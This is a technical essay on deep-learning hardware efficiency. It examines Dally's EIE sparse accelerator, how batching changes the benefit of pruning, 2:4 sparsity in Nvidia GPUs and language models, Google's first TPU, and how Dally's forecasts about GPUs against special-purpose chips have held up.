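To run a layer, EIE finds each nonzero activation in turn and sends it to all 64 elements, along with its position j. Each element looks up where its share of column j starts and ends, and reads the weights stored there. It expands each 4-bit code to a 16-bit value, multiplies that value by the activation, and adds the product to the running total for the matching output. It identifies that output by adding up the zero counts. If an activation is zero, EIE skips the whole column. Because of ReLU, about 65% of the input activations in AlexNet's fully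 connected layers are zero.

The work is uneven because some elements have more weights in a given column than others. Each element therefore queues up to eight activations so that it can keep working while others catch up. If the queue held only one activation, the elements would be idle about half the time.

In his slides, Dally predicted the energy saving by multiplying three factors:

120 × 35 × 3 = 12,600

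The 120 comes from reading SRAM instead of DRAM, the 35 from compression and the 3 from skipping zero activations. The reported saving over a Titan X, averaged over nine layers, was 3,400 times. In the published paper, Han and colleagues replaced the 35 with 10 for pruning and 8 for 4-bit weights, which raised the prediction to 28,800. They attributed the shortfall to storing each weight's position and to EIE's older 45-nanometre technology. The original 35 seems closer to the truth, because each weight and its position together take 8 bits instead of 32, so the data shrinks by 10 × 4 = 40 times, not 80.

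The 3,400-fold figure comes from a simulator and a synthesized chip design, not a manufactured chip. It covers only layers that multiply a matrix by a vector, not convolutional layers. The GPU in the comparison ran the uncompressed network on one input at a time. Separately from any effect of compression, EIE's 16-bit arithmetic lowered AlexNet's accuracy by half a percentage point.

### What batching does to the advantage

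One of the tutorial's own tables shows how much depends on running one input at a time. These are its timings for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, in microseconds per input:

| | One input | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan X, all weights | 541.5 | 19.8 |
| Titan X, pruned | 134.8 | 94.6 |
| EIE, compressed | 30.3 | – |

For a single input, pruning makes the Titan X GPU four times as fast, because it spends most of its time fetching weights and pruning leaves fewer to fetch. With a batch of 64, pruning makes it almost five times slower. The GPU already uses each weight 64 times per fetch, so fetching fewer weights saves little time, and the scattered pattern of the remaining weights keeps it from using its arithmetic units efficiently.

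With a batch of 64, pruning slowed both the Titan X and the Core i7 on all nine layers in the table, the Titan X by factors of 2.3 to 5.8. *Deep Compression* says only that with batching the pruned network "no longer shows its advantage".

EIE is 18 times as fast as the GPU running the unpruned layer on a single input, but takes about 50% longer per input than the GPU does with a batch of 64. Han and colleagues measured the Titan X's power on this layer at 157 W for single inputs and 168 W for batches, while EIE's estimated power is 0.59 W. The GPU therefore uses about 4,800 times as much energy as EIE for a single input, and about 190 times as much per input when it can batch. Pruning of this kind therefore made most sense for a car or a phone that has to respond to each input immediately.

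### Two weights in every four

Nvidia later adopted a more regular form of pruning, called 2:4 structured sparsity, in its A100 GPU, released in 2020. At least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two, each with a 2-bit position that it uses to pick out the matching activation. Every group of four involves the same amount of work, so the arithmetic units stay busy even with large batches. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) puts the gain in arithmetic speed at nearly 2 times. However, removing more than half of the weights doesn't make the hardware any faster.

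Nvidia's method in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) is close to the one from 2015. A developer trains the network, prunes it to the 2:4 pattern and repeats the training. This preserved accuracy on a wide range of networks but doubled the training time.

Nvidia also counts sparsity in its headline figures. In *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, Dally (2021) lists the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second for ordinary networks and 1,248 trillion for sparse ones. His chart of a 317-fold gain in GPU inference performance over eight years uses the larger number, so the gain for an unpruned network is about 158-fold.

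Few people seem to use 2:4 sparsity for language models. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and compressing these models, removed support for it in 2026 because few users relied on it. But Nvidia has kept sparse Tensor Cores in every generation since the A100, and AMD and Meta also support the pattern in their chips, according to *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026).

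Batch size also affects the speedup here, but in the opposite direction from 2015. Lee and colleagues timed a language model's matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B200 and found that 2:4 sparsity made them up to twice as fast with many inputs at once. With few inputs, it gave little speedup and was sometimes slower than using all the weights.

### Pruning or quantizing a language model

The larger obstacle is accuracy. Lee and colleagues pruned Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, without retraining it. They applied the 2:4 pattern to its MLP layers, the fully connected layers in each transformer block. The model's average score on four tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT, the best of the three existing methods they tried, and to 19.0 with Wanda, a simpler method. SparseGPT uses Hassibi and Stork's 1993 formula to choose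 which weights to remove and adjusts the others to compensate, so the older approach has proved useful where full retraining is too expensive.

By contrast, Han and colleagues could remove half of AlexNet's weights with no loss of accuracy, even without retraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they could remove any half, while the 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every group of four weights, even if all four matter.

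Lee and colleagues got better results by pruning less. Their method applies the 2:4 pattern to only part of each matrix. Removing a quarter of the MLP weights gave an average score of 70.8, and removing three-eighths gave 67.8. The method lowered scores by one to four points and sped up text generation modestly, to at most 1.2 times the original speed.

Qin asked whether a developer who wants a smaller or faster model should add 2:4 sparsity or use fewer bits. The answer depends partly on how much space each option takes. Pruning four 8-bit weights to two leaves 16 bits for the values and 4 for their positions, or 5 bits per original weight. In general, 2:4 sparsity with 2m-bit values takes as much space as keeping every weight at m + 1 bits. Pruning half of the weights in a 4-bit model therefore saves only a quarter of their space, so the fair comparison is with 3-bit weights.

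On two language models with 8 billion weights each, storing weights in fewer bits gave smaller errors than pruning them at every size Qin tested. The gap was more than tenfold at around 8 bits and almost closed at around 3. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, but extra precision in the remaining weights can't restore the ones that pruning removed. Pruning was also slower. In theory, 16-bit arithmetic with weights pruned to 2:4 sparsity runs as fast as ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but it reached only 74% to 89% of the 8-bit speed on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

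Sparsity is more useful once a model uses the lowest precision the GPU supports. Adding it at that point made the models' linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. On an H100, a retrained 2:4 sparse model processed prompts 27% faster than the unpruned 8-bit model, with similar accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Retraining is the difficult part. In Qin's runs, the model recovered its ability to predict text within 250 million tokens, but its GSM8K score stalled far below that of Sparse-Llama, which another team retrained on 13 billion tokens. This is a good reason to distrust pruning results based only on text prediction. The 4-bit sparse format on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips uses a stricter pattern, and Qin's retraining did not restore usable reasoning with it.

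These results differ greatly from what Dally said in 2018. In the talk that Hart transcribed, he claimed that recurrent networks and multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) typically need only about 10% of their weights and 30% of their activations, and so 3% of the multiplications. Those figures match AlexNet's two largest fully connected layers, but don't quite match NeuralTalk, the image-captioning recurrent network in the EIE tests. NeuralTalk needed only 10% to 11% of its weights, but none of its activations were zero, so it needed the same share of the multiplications.

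The 2026 results suggest that pruning a large language model to 10% of its weights is impractical, since removing even half of them does damage that takes extensive retraining to repair. They don't prove that the other 90% are necessary. AlexNet's retraining took longer than its original training, and hardly anyone would retrain a large language model for that long just to prune it. Even with the 35-fold compression achieved on AlexNet, a model with 32 billion weights would shrink from 128 GB at 32 bits to about 3.7 GB, still far too large for the SRAM on an ordinary chip.

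Mixture-of-experts models such as Nemotron 3 Ultra skip most of their weights for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Skipping experts saves arithmetic and memory reads but doesn't help the model fit on a chip.

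## Special-purpose chips against GPUs, and how the forecasts fared

Dally reviewed several special-purpose designs in 2015, including EIE, and he was less enthusiastic about such chips than EIE's 3,400-fold energy saving might suggest. He estimated that special-purpose hardware does only about twice as much arithmetic per joule as a GPU working in FP16, and he thought it does no better than a GPU on memory-limited layers. The "big win", he said, comes when the entire network fits on the chip, or when the chip can work directly on a highly compressed network. He also warned that a fixed design is a poor choice if the algorithm is likely to change. He dismissed FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can rewire after manufacture, as "just inefficient ASICs".

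### Checking the factor of two

Dally's slides contain enough figures to check the factor of two, though he doesn't explain in them where it comes from. The table shows billions of operations per second per watt, first at each chip's peak and then when multiplying a matrix by a single vector.

| Chip | Type | Process | Peak | Matrix times vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X | GPU, 32-bit | 28 nm | 24 | 0.55 |
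| Tegra K1 | Mobile GPU, 32-bit | 28 nm | 46 | 0.73 |
| Tegra X1 | Mobile GPU, 16-bit | 20 nm | 100 | – |
| A-Eye | FPGA, 16-bit | – | 19.5 | 0.12 |
| DaDianNao | Special-purpose, 16-bit | 28 nm | 349 | 12.8 |
| EIE | Special-purpose, 16-bit arithmetic | 45 nm | 173 | 160 |

Most of these numbers come from a comparison by Han and colleagues for the EIE paper. The comparison lists the Titan X's peak as 12.9, but Dally's slide on that GPU lists 24. The lower figure apparently counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, whereas EIE's figure counts them as two.

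At peak, DaDianNao is 3.5 times as efficient as the Tegra X1 and EIE is 1.7 times as efficient, so "about two" is a fair summary of these designs. The comparison is loose, though, because the X1's figure assumes a typical power of 10 W and would fall to 67 at its rated maximum of 15 W. The X1 also benefits from newer manufacturing technology, and about half of DaDianNao's power goes to its links with other chips, which do no arithmetic.

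One design in the deck, DaDianNao's earlier relative DianNao, doesn't fit the estimate. It performs 452 billion operations a second on 485 milliwatts, or about 930 billion a second per watt. That is nine times the X1's figure, on much older 65-nanometre technology. The 485 milliwatts exclude the power used by the DRAM that holds all of DianNao's data, which may be why Dally gave the number little weight.

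### Keeping the weights on the chip

The DianNao family is also good evidence for Dally's point about memory. ShiDianNao, a version for small vision networks, kept all its weights and activations in 288 kilobytes of SRAM. In its designers' tests on ten networks, it was only 1.9 times as fast as a DianNao with the same number of multipliers (64), but it used 1/63 of the energy. The drawback was that it could hold only about 64,000 weights, roughly a thousandth of AlexNet's.

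DaDianNao was the version for larger networks. It used embedded DRAM, which puts DRAM cells on the processor chip and fits nearly three times as many bits into a given area as SRAM. Its designers calculated that reading 256 bits from ordinary DRAM takes 321 times as much energy as reading them from embedded DRAM. One chip held about 12 million weights, and a larger network could be spread over up to 64 chips.

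In the matrix-vector column, DaDianNao is 23 times as efficient as the Titan X and EIE is 291 times as efficient. DaDianNao's figure is probably too low, because Han and colleagues assumed that its memory delivers 410 gigabytes a second, while its designers describe fetching 65,536 bits every clock cycle, or about 5 terabytes a second. Correcting for this would bring DaDianNao almost level with EIE. EIE would still use far less energy per layer, because its figure doesn't count the multiplications it skips.

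Dally expected so little from chips that read their weights from DRAM because fetching the weights takes so much energy. At 20 pJ per bit, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 320 pJ, and the chip performs two operations with it. Even if everything else used no energy, the chip could not exceed about 6 billion operations per second per watt.

The Titan X is well below that ceiling, though, so "no better than a GPU" is too strong. Reading DRAM at its full rate of 336 gigabytes a second would take about 54 W. The table's figure assumes the GPU draws its rated maximum of 250 W, though it probably draws less on a layer of this kind. A special-purpose chip with the same memory would be no faster, but it could save some of the power that doesn't go to DRAM.

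### FPGAs and faster algorithms

An FPGA contains some ready-made multipliers and memories, which Dally considered efficient. The rest of its logic consists of small lookup tables that the customer programs, and he estimated that these perform 30 to 100 times fewer operations per joule than an ASIC. In the 2018 talk that Hart transcribed, he said the difference was "almost exactly 100 times".

A neural network relies mostly on the ready-made multipliers, so the penalty is smaller in practice. In its test, Microsoft reported 4,129 images a second for the Titan X and 369 for an FPGA. The GPU did about six times as many operations per joule, counting the power of the whole server. Microsoft still put FPGAs in its data centres, partly because it could reuse them for search and compression.

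Dally's example of a changing algorithm was convolution by fast Fourier transform (FFT). The transform turns an image into a set of frequencies, and convolving two images then amounts to multiplying their frequencies one by one. Take K input maps and J output maps of N by N pixels, with M by M kernels. The two methods need

direct: K · J · M² · N²

FFT: 4 · K · J · N² + C · (K + J) · 2N² log N

operations, where C is a constant. The 4 is there because multiplying two complex numbers takes four ordinary multiplications. With many maps, the transforms in the second term become a small part of the total, since the chip computes each one once and uses it many times. The saving then approaches M²/4, which is 2.25 for a 3 by 3 kernel and 30 for an 11 by 11 kernel. Dally's slide gives about 2 and 25.

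A chip hardwired for direct convolution, with twice the efficiency of a GPU, would therefore only match a GPU running the faster algorithm on 3 by 3 kernels, and would be about 12 times worse on 11 by 11 kernels.

Designers can avoid this if they know the better algorithm in time. Winograd's method, which Lavin and Gray used, computes a 2 by 2 block of outputs for a 3 by 3 kernel with 16 multiplications instead of 36. By 2018, Nvidia had built it into one of its own accelerators. The switch to transformers was a bigger change, and nobody at the tutorial could have planned for it. It would have made a chip that could only convolve obsolete, but transformers still spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

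### Google's first TPU

When Dally spoke, Google already had a chip for multiplying matrices, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its data centres, but the public didn't know. Google began using the chip in 2015 and announced it at its I/O conference in 2016, according to The Register's *Revealed* (2017).

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gave the details a year later. In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if each user searched by voice for three minutes a day. Its engineers tried FPGAs first and dropped them because they couldn't compete with GPUs. They then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

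The TPU's core is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. Each multiplier holds one weight while activations move across the grid from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads an activation from its buffer once and uses it up to 256 times. Control circuits occupy only 2% of the chip. The chip loads the weights from DRAM and uses its 28 megabytes of on-chip memory mainly for activations and running totals.

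Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card, using six applications that represented 95% of Google's inference work. The TPU was 15 times as fast on average, weighted by how much Google used each application. It also did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt, or 14 to 16 times including the host server's power. These ratios apply at full load, and they cite evidence that servers are fully busy less than 10% of the time. At a tenth of full load, the TPU drew 88% of its maximum power on one application, compared with 66% for the K80.

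The K80 was a weak baseline. Nvidia's Ian Buck replied, in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, that the company had designed the K80's Kepler architecture in 2009, before anyone had tried deep learning research on GPUs. The K80 also calculated in 32-bit floating point. Jouppi and colleagues left out the newer Maxwell generation, which includes the Titan X, because it lacked the error protection they required.

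A fairer comparison is with the P40, a 2016 Nvidia GPU that can do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 250 W. The TPU's peak was 92 trillion with a rated maximum of 75 W, or 6.5 times as many per watt, and it used older manufacturing technology. This compares only peak rates, but the ratio is well above Dally's factor of two.

The results for memory-limited work are mixed. Four of the six applications were memory-limited on the TPU, and one of those ran no faster than on the K80. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast on average, excluding time on the host server. These findings are what Dally would have predicted.

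But on the other three memory-limited applications the TPU was 8 to 60 times as fast as the K80, even though its DRAM delivered about a fifth as much data per second. Smaller weights and batching both helped. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could meet that limit only with batches of 16, while the TPU could use batches of 200. A service with millions of users can collect 200 requests very quickly, though Dally had assumed that real-time inference can't be batched. The TPU was therefore much faster without fitting whole networks on the chip or compressing them beyond 8 bits, a possibility Dally had not allowed for.

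### Dally's reply

In his 2018 talk, Dally argued that GPUs had since absorbed most of the TPU's advantage. Any programmable chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and fetching the numbers it works on. He put this overhead at 30 pJ. If the instruction is a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 pJ, the overhead is 20 times the useful work. (A GPU shares each instruction among 32 parallel threads, so he acknowledged that this exaggerates the problem.)

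A Tensor Core instruction does much more arithmetic. It multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dally put the energy for this arithmetic at 110 pJ, so the same 30 pJ of overhead is a much smaller share of the total. He argued that a chip that could only multiply matrices would save at most that overhead, and that its owner could not program it for new kinds of layer.

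Dally gives the overhead as 27% in his 2018 slides and 22% in 2021, with the same energies. The 2018 figure divides the overhead by the arithmetic energy (30/110), while the 2021 figure evidently divides it by the total (30/140, or 21.4%). Both are valid. The GPU uses 27% more energy than an ideal fixed chip, and the fixed chip would save 21% of the GPU's energy. But the 2021 table is inconsistent, because it still lists overheads of 2,000% and 500% for older instructions, and a share of the total can't exceed 100%.

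The 500% overhead is for the dot-product instruction of the Pascal generation, which includes the P40. Pascal therefore used six times as much energy as the arithmetic needed, which is close to the TPU's 6.5-fold advantage in peak efficiency. By these numbers, a factor of two was too low for the GPUs of 2015 and too high for those with Tensor Cores.

The 30 pJ figure probably doesn't cover all of the overhead. Dally uses it for every instruction, although a Tensor Core instruction has to fetch three matrices. Together they hold 128 bytes, and at the 5 pJ per 32 bits in his energy table, reading them from a small SRAM would take 160 pJ. Reading them from a GPU's registers may well take less energy, but probably still more than 30 pJ. The TPU's large grid is designed to reduce these reads.

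His argument also leaves out the price of the chip, the energy for moving data between DRAM, on-chip memory and registers, and the power used by the parts of a GPU that neural networks don't need. Dally did compare whole chips on speed, putting Nvidia's V100, the first GPU with Tensor Cores, at 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the TPU at 45 trillion. He evidently meant a later TPU, since the first one worked only with integers. But speed alone doesn't show which chip uses less energy for the same work.

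Nvidia's own research suggests that the gap can be much wider than 27%. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) describes a small test chip for inference that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100 GPU, from the same 5-nanometre generation, reaches about 2.9 trillion at 8 bits without sparsity. Much of this 33-fold difference comes from the test chip's use of 4-bit numbers, matrices that were half zeros and a very low voltage, and the chip had no DRAM to power. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that a specialised design has almost no energy left to save.

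Nvidia earns its money from GPUs, so Dally had a commercial incentive to present programmability as adding almost no overhead. Even so, the company was building fixed-function accelerators for cars, where power is limited. In 2019 The Next Platform reported that Dally likened the accelerator in Nvidia's Xavier chip to Google's TPU.

### Who would supply training and inference

Dally's view of which hardware to use for inference changed more than once. In 2015 he recommended single GPUs for inference in data centres and the Tegra X1 for cars and other mobile devices. He recommended an ASIC for buyers who wanted the best possible efficiency, if their model fitted on it and their algorithm was stable. Ten months later, at Berkeley, he forecast that "Fixed-function hardware will dominate inference" and "GPUs will dominate training". By 2018 he was recommending GPUs for both training and inference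 in data centres because of the Tensor Core.

The training forecast has mostly held. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Google is the large exception. Epoch AI also reports that Google had the most computing power of the four biggest owners of AI chips at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The first TPU could only do inference, but later TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chip can also train models.

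The inference forecast is harder to judge, partly because these totals don't separate inference from training. If "fixed-function" means a chip that isn't a GPU, the forecast has probably failed in data centres, since Nvidia's share is so large. If the term includes any circuit that can only multiply matrices, Dally was right, because Tensor Cores do most of the arithmetic in Nvidia's GPUs. But then fixed-function hardware dominates training as well, and his distinction between training and inference disappears. In 2016 he contrasted fixed-function hardware with GPUs, so the first reading is closer to what he meant.

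His advice to make sure the model fits on the chip has become much harder to follow. At 4.5 bits per weight, a language model with 50 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, which would require about 220 chips with 128 megabytes of SRAM each. Some companies build inference systems that spread the weights across the SRAM of many chips, much as DaDianNao proposed in 2014. Nvidia has licensed technology from one of them, Groq. This suggests that Nvidia sees value in the approach, though not that it will replace GPUs that use DRAM.

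Dally correctly predicted that training clusters would grow, but he was far too cautious about how much. In 2016 he put the limit of useful parallelism at 10 petaflops (10 million billion operations a second), rising to 100 "in near future". Those limits equal 500 and 5,000 of Nvidia's P100 GPUs, each doing 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second. By 2023 a single H100 could do one petaflop, and Dally's slides described networks linking tens of thousands of GPUs. Even 10,000 H100s have a combined peak of 10,000 petaflops, a hundred times his higher forecast.

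### Progress without Moore's law

Dally said in 2015 that Moore's law was over, meaning that new manufacturing technology no longer made processors much faster. In 2018 he said that each new generation of the technology used to allow about 3 times as many operations per joule than the last, but now allowed about 1.1 times as many.

His 2023 talk provides a rough test. Between 2012 and 2023, the peak inference speed of Nvidia's best chip rose about a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second. Dally divided the gain into four parts.

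| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 16 |
| Complex instructions, including Tensor Cores | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Manufacturing contributed a 2.5-fold improvement over three steps, from 28 to 16, 7 and then 5 nanometres, or about 1.36-fold per step. At the old rate of threefold per step, it would have contributed a 27-fold improvement. Dally was somewhat too pessimistic about each generation, but right that the old rate had ended. The comparison is imperfect because his 2018 figures measure energy and the 2023 figures measure speed.

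The thousandfold total counts sparsity, as does the 317-fold figure in Dally's 2021 slides, so the gain for an unpruned network was only about 500-fold. Power also rose from 300 W to 700 W by his figures, so the gain per watt was about 430-fold with sparsity and 215-fold without.

Number formats and complex instructions together account for a factor of 200. The first TPU had both, using 8-bit numbers and a single instruction for multiplying large matrices. GPUs kept their lead largely by adopting the features that made special-purpose chips efficient.
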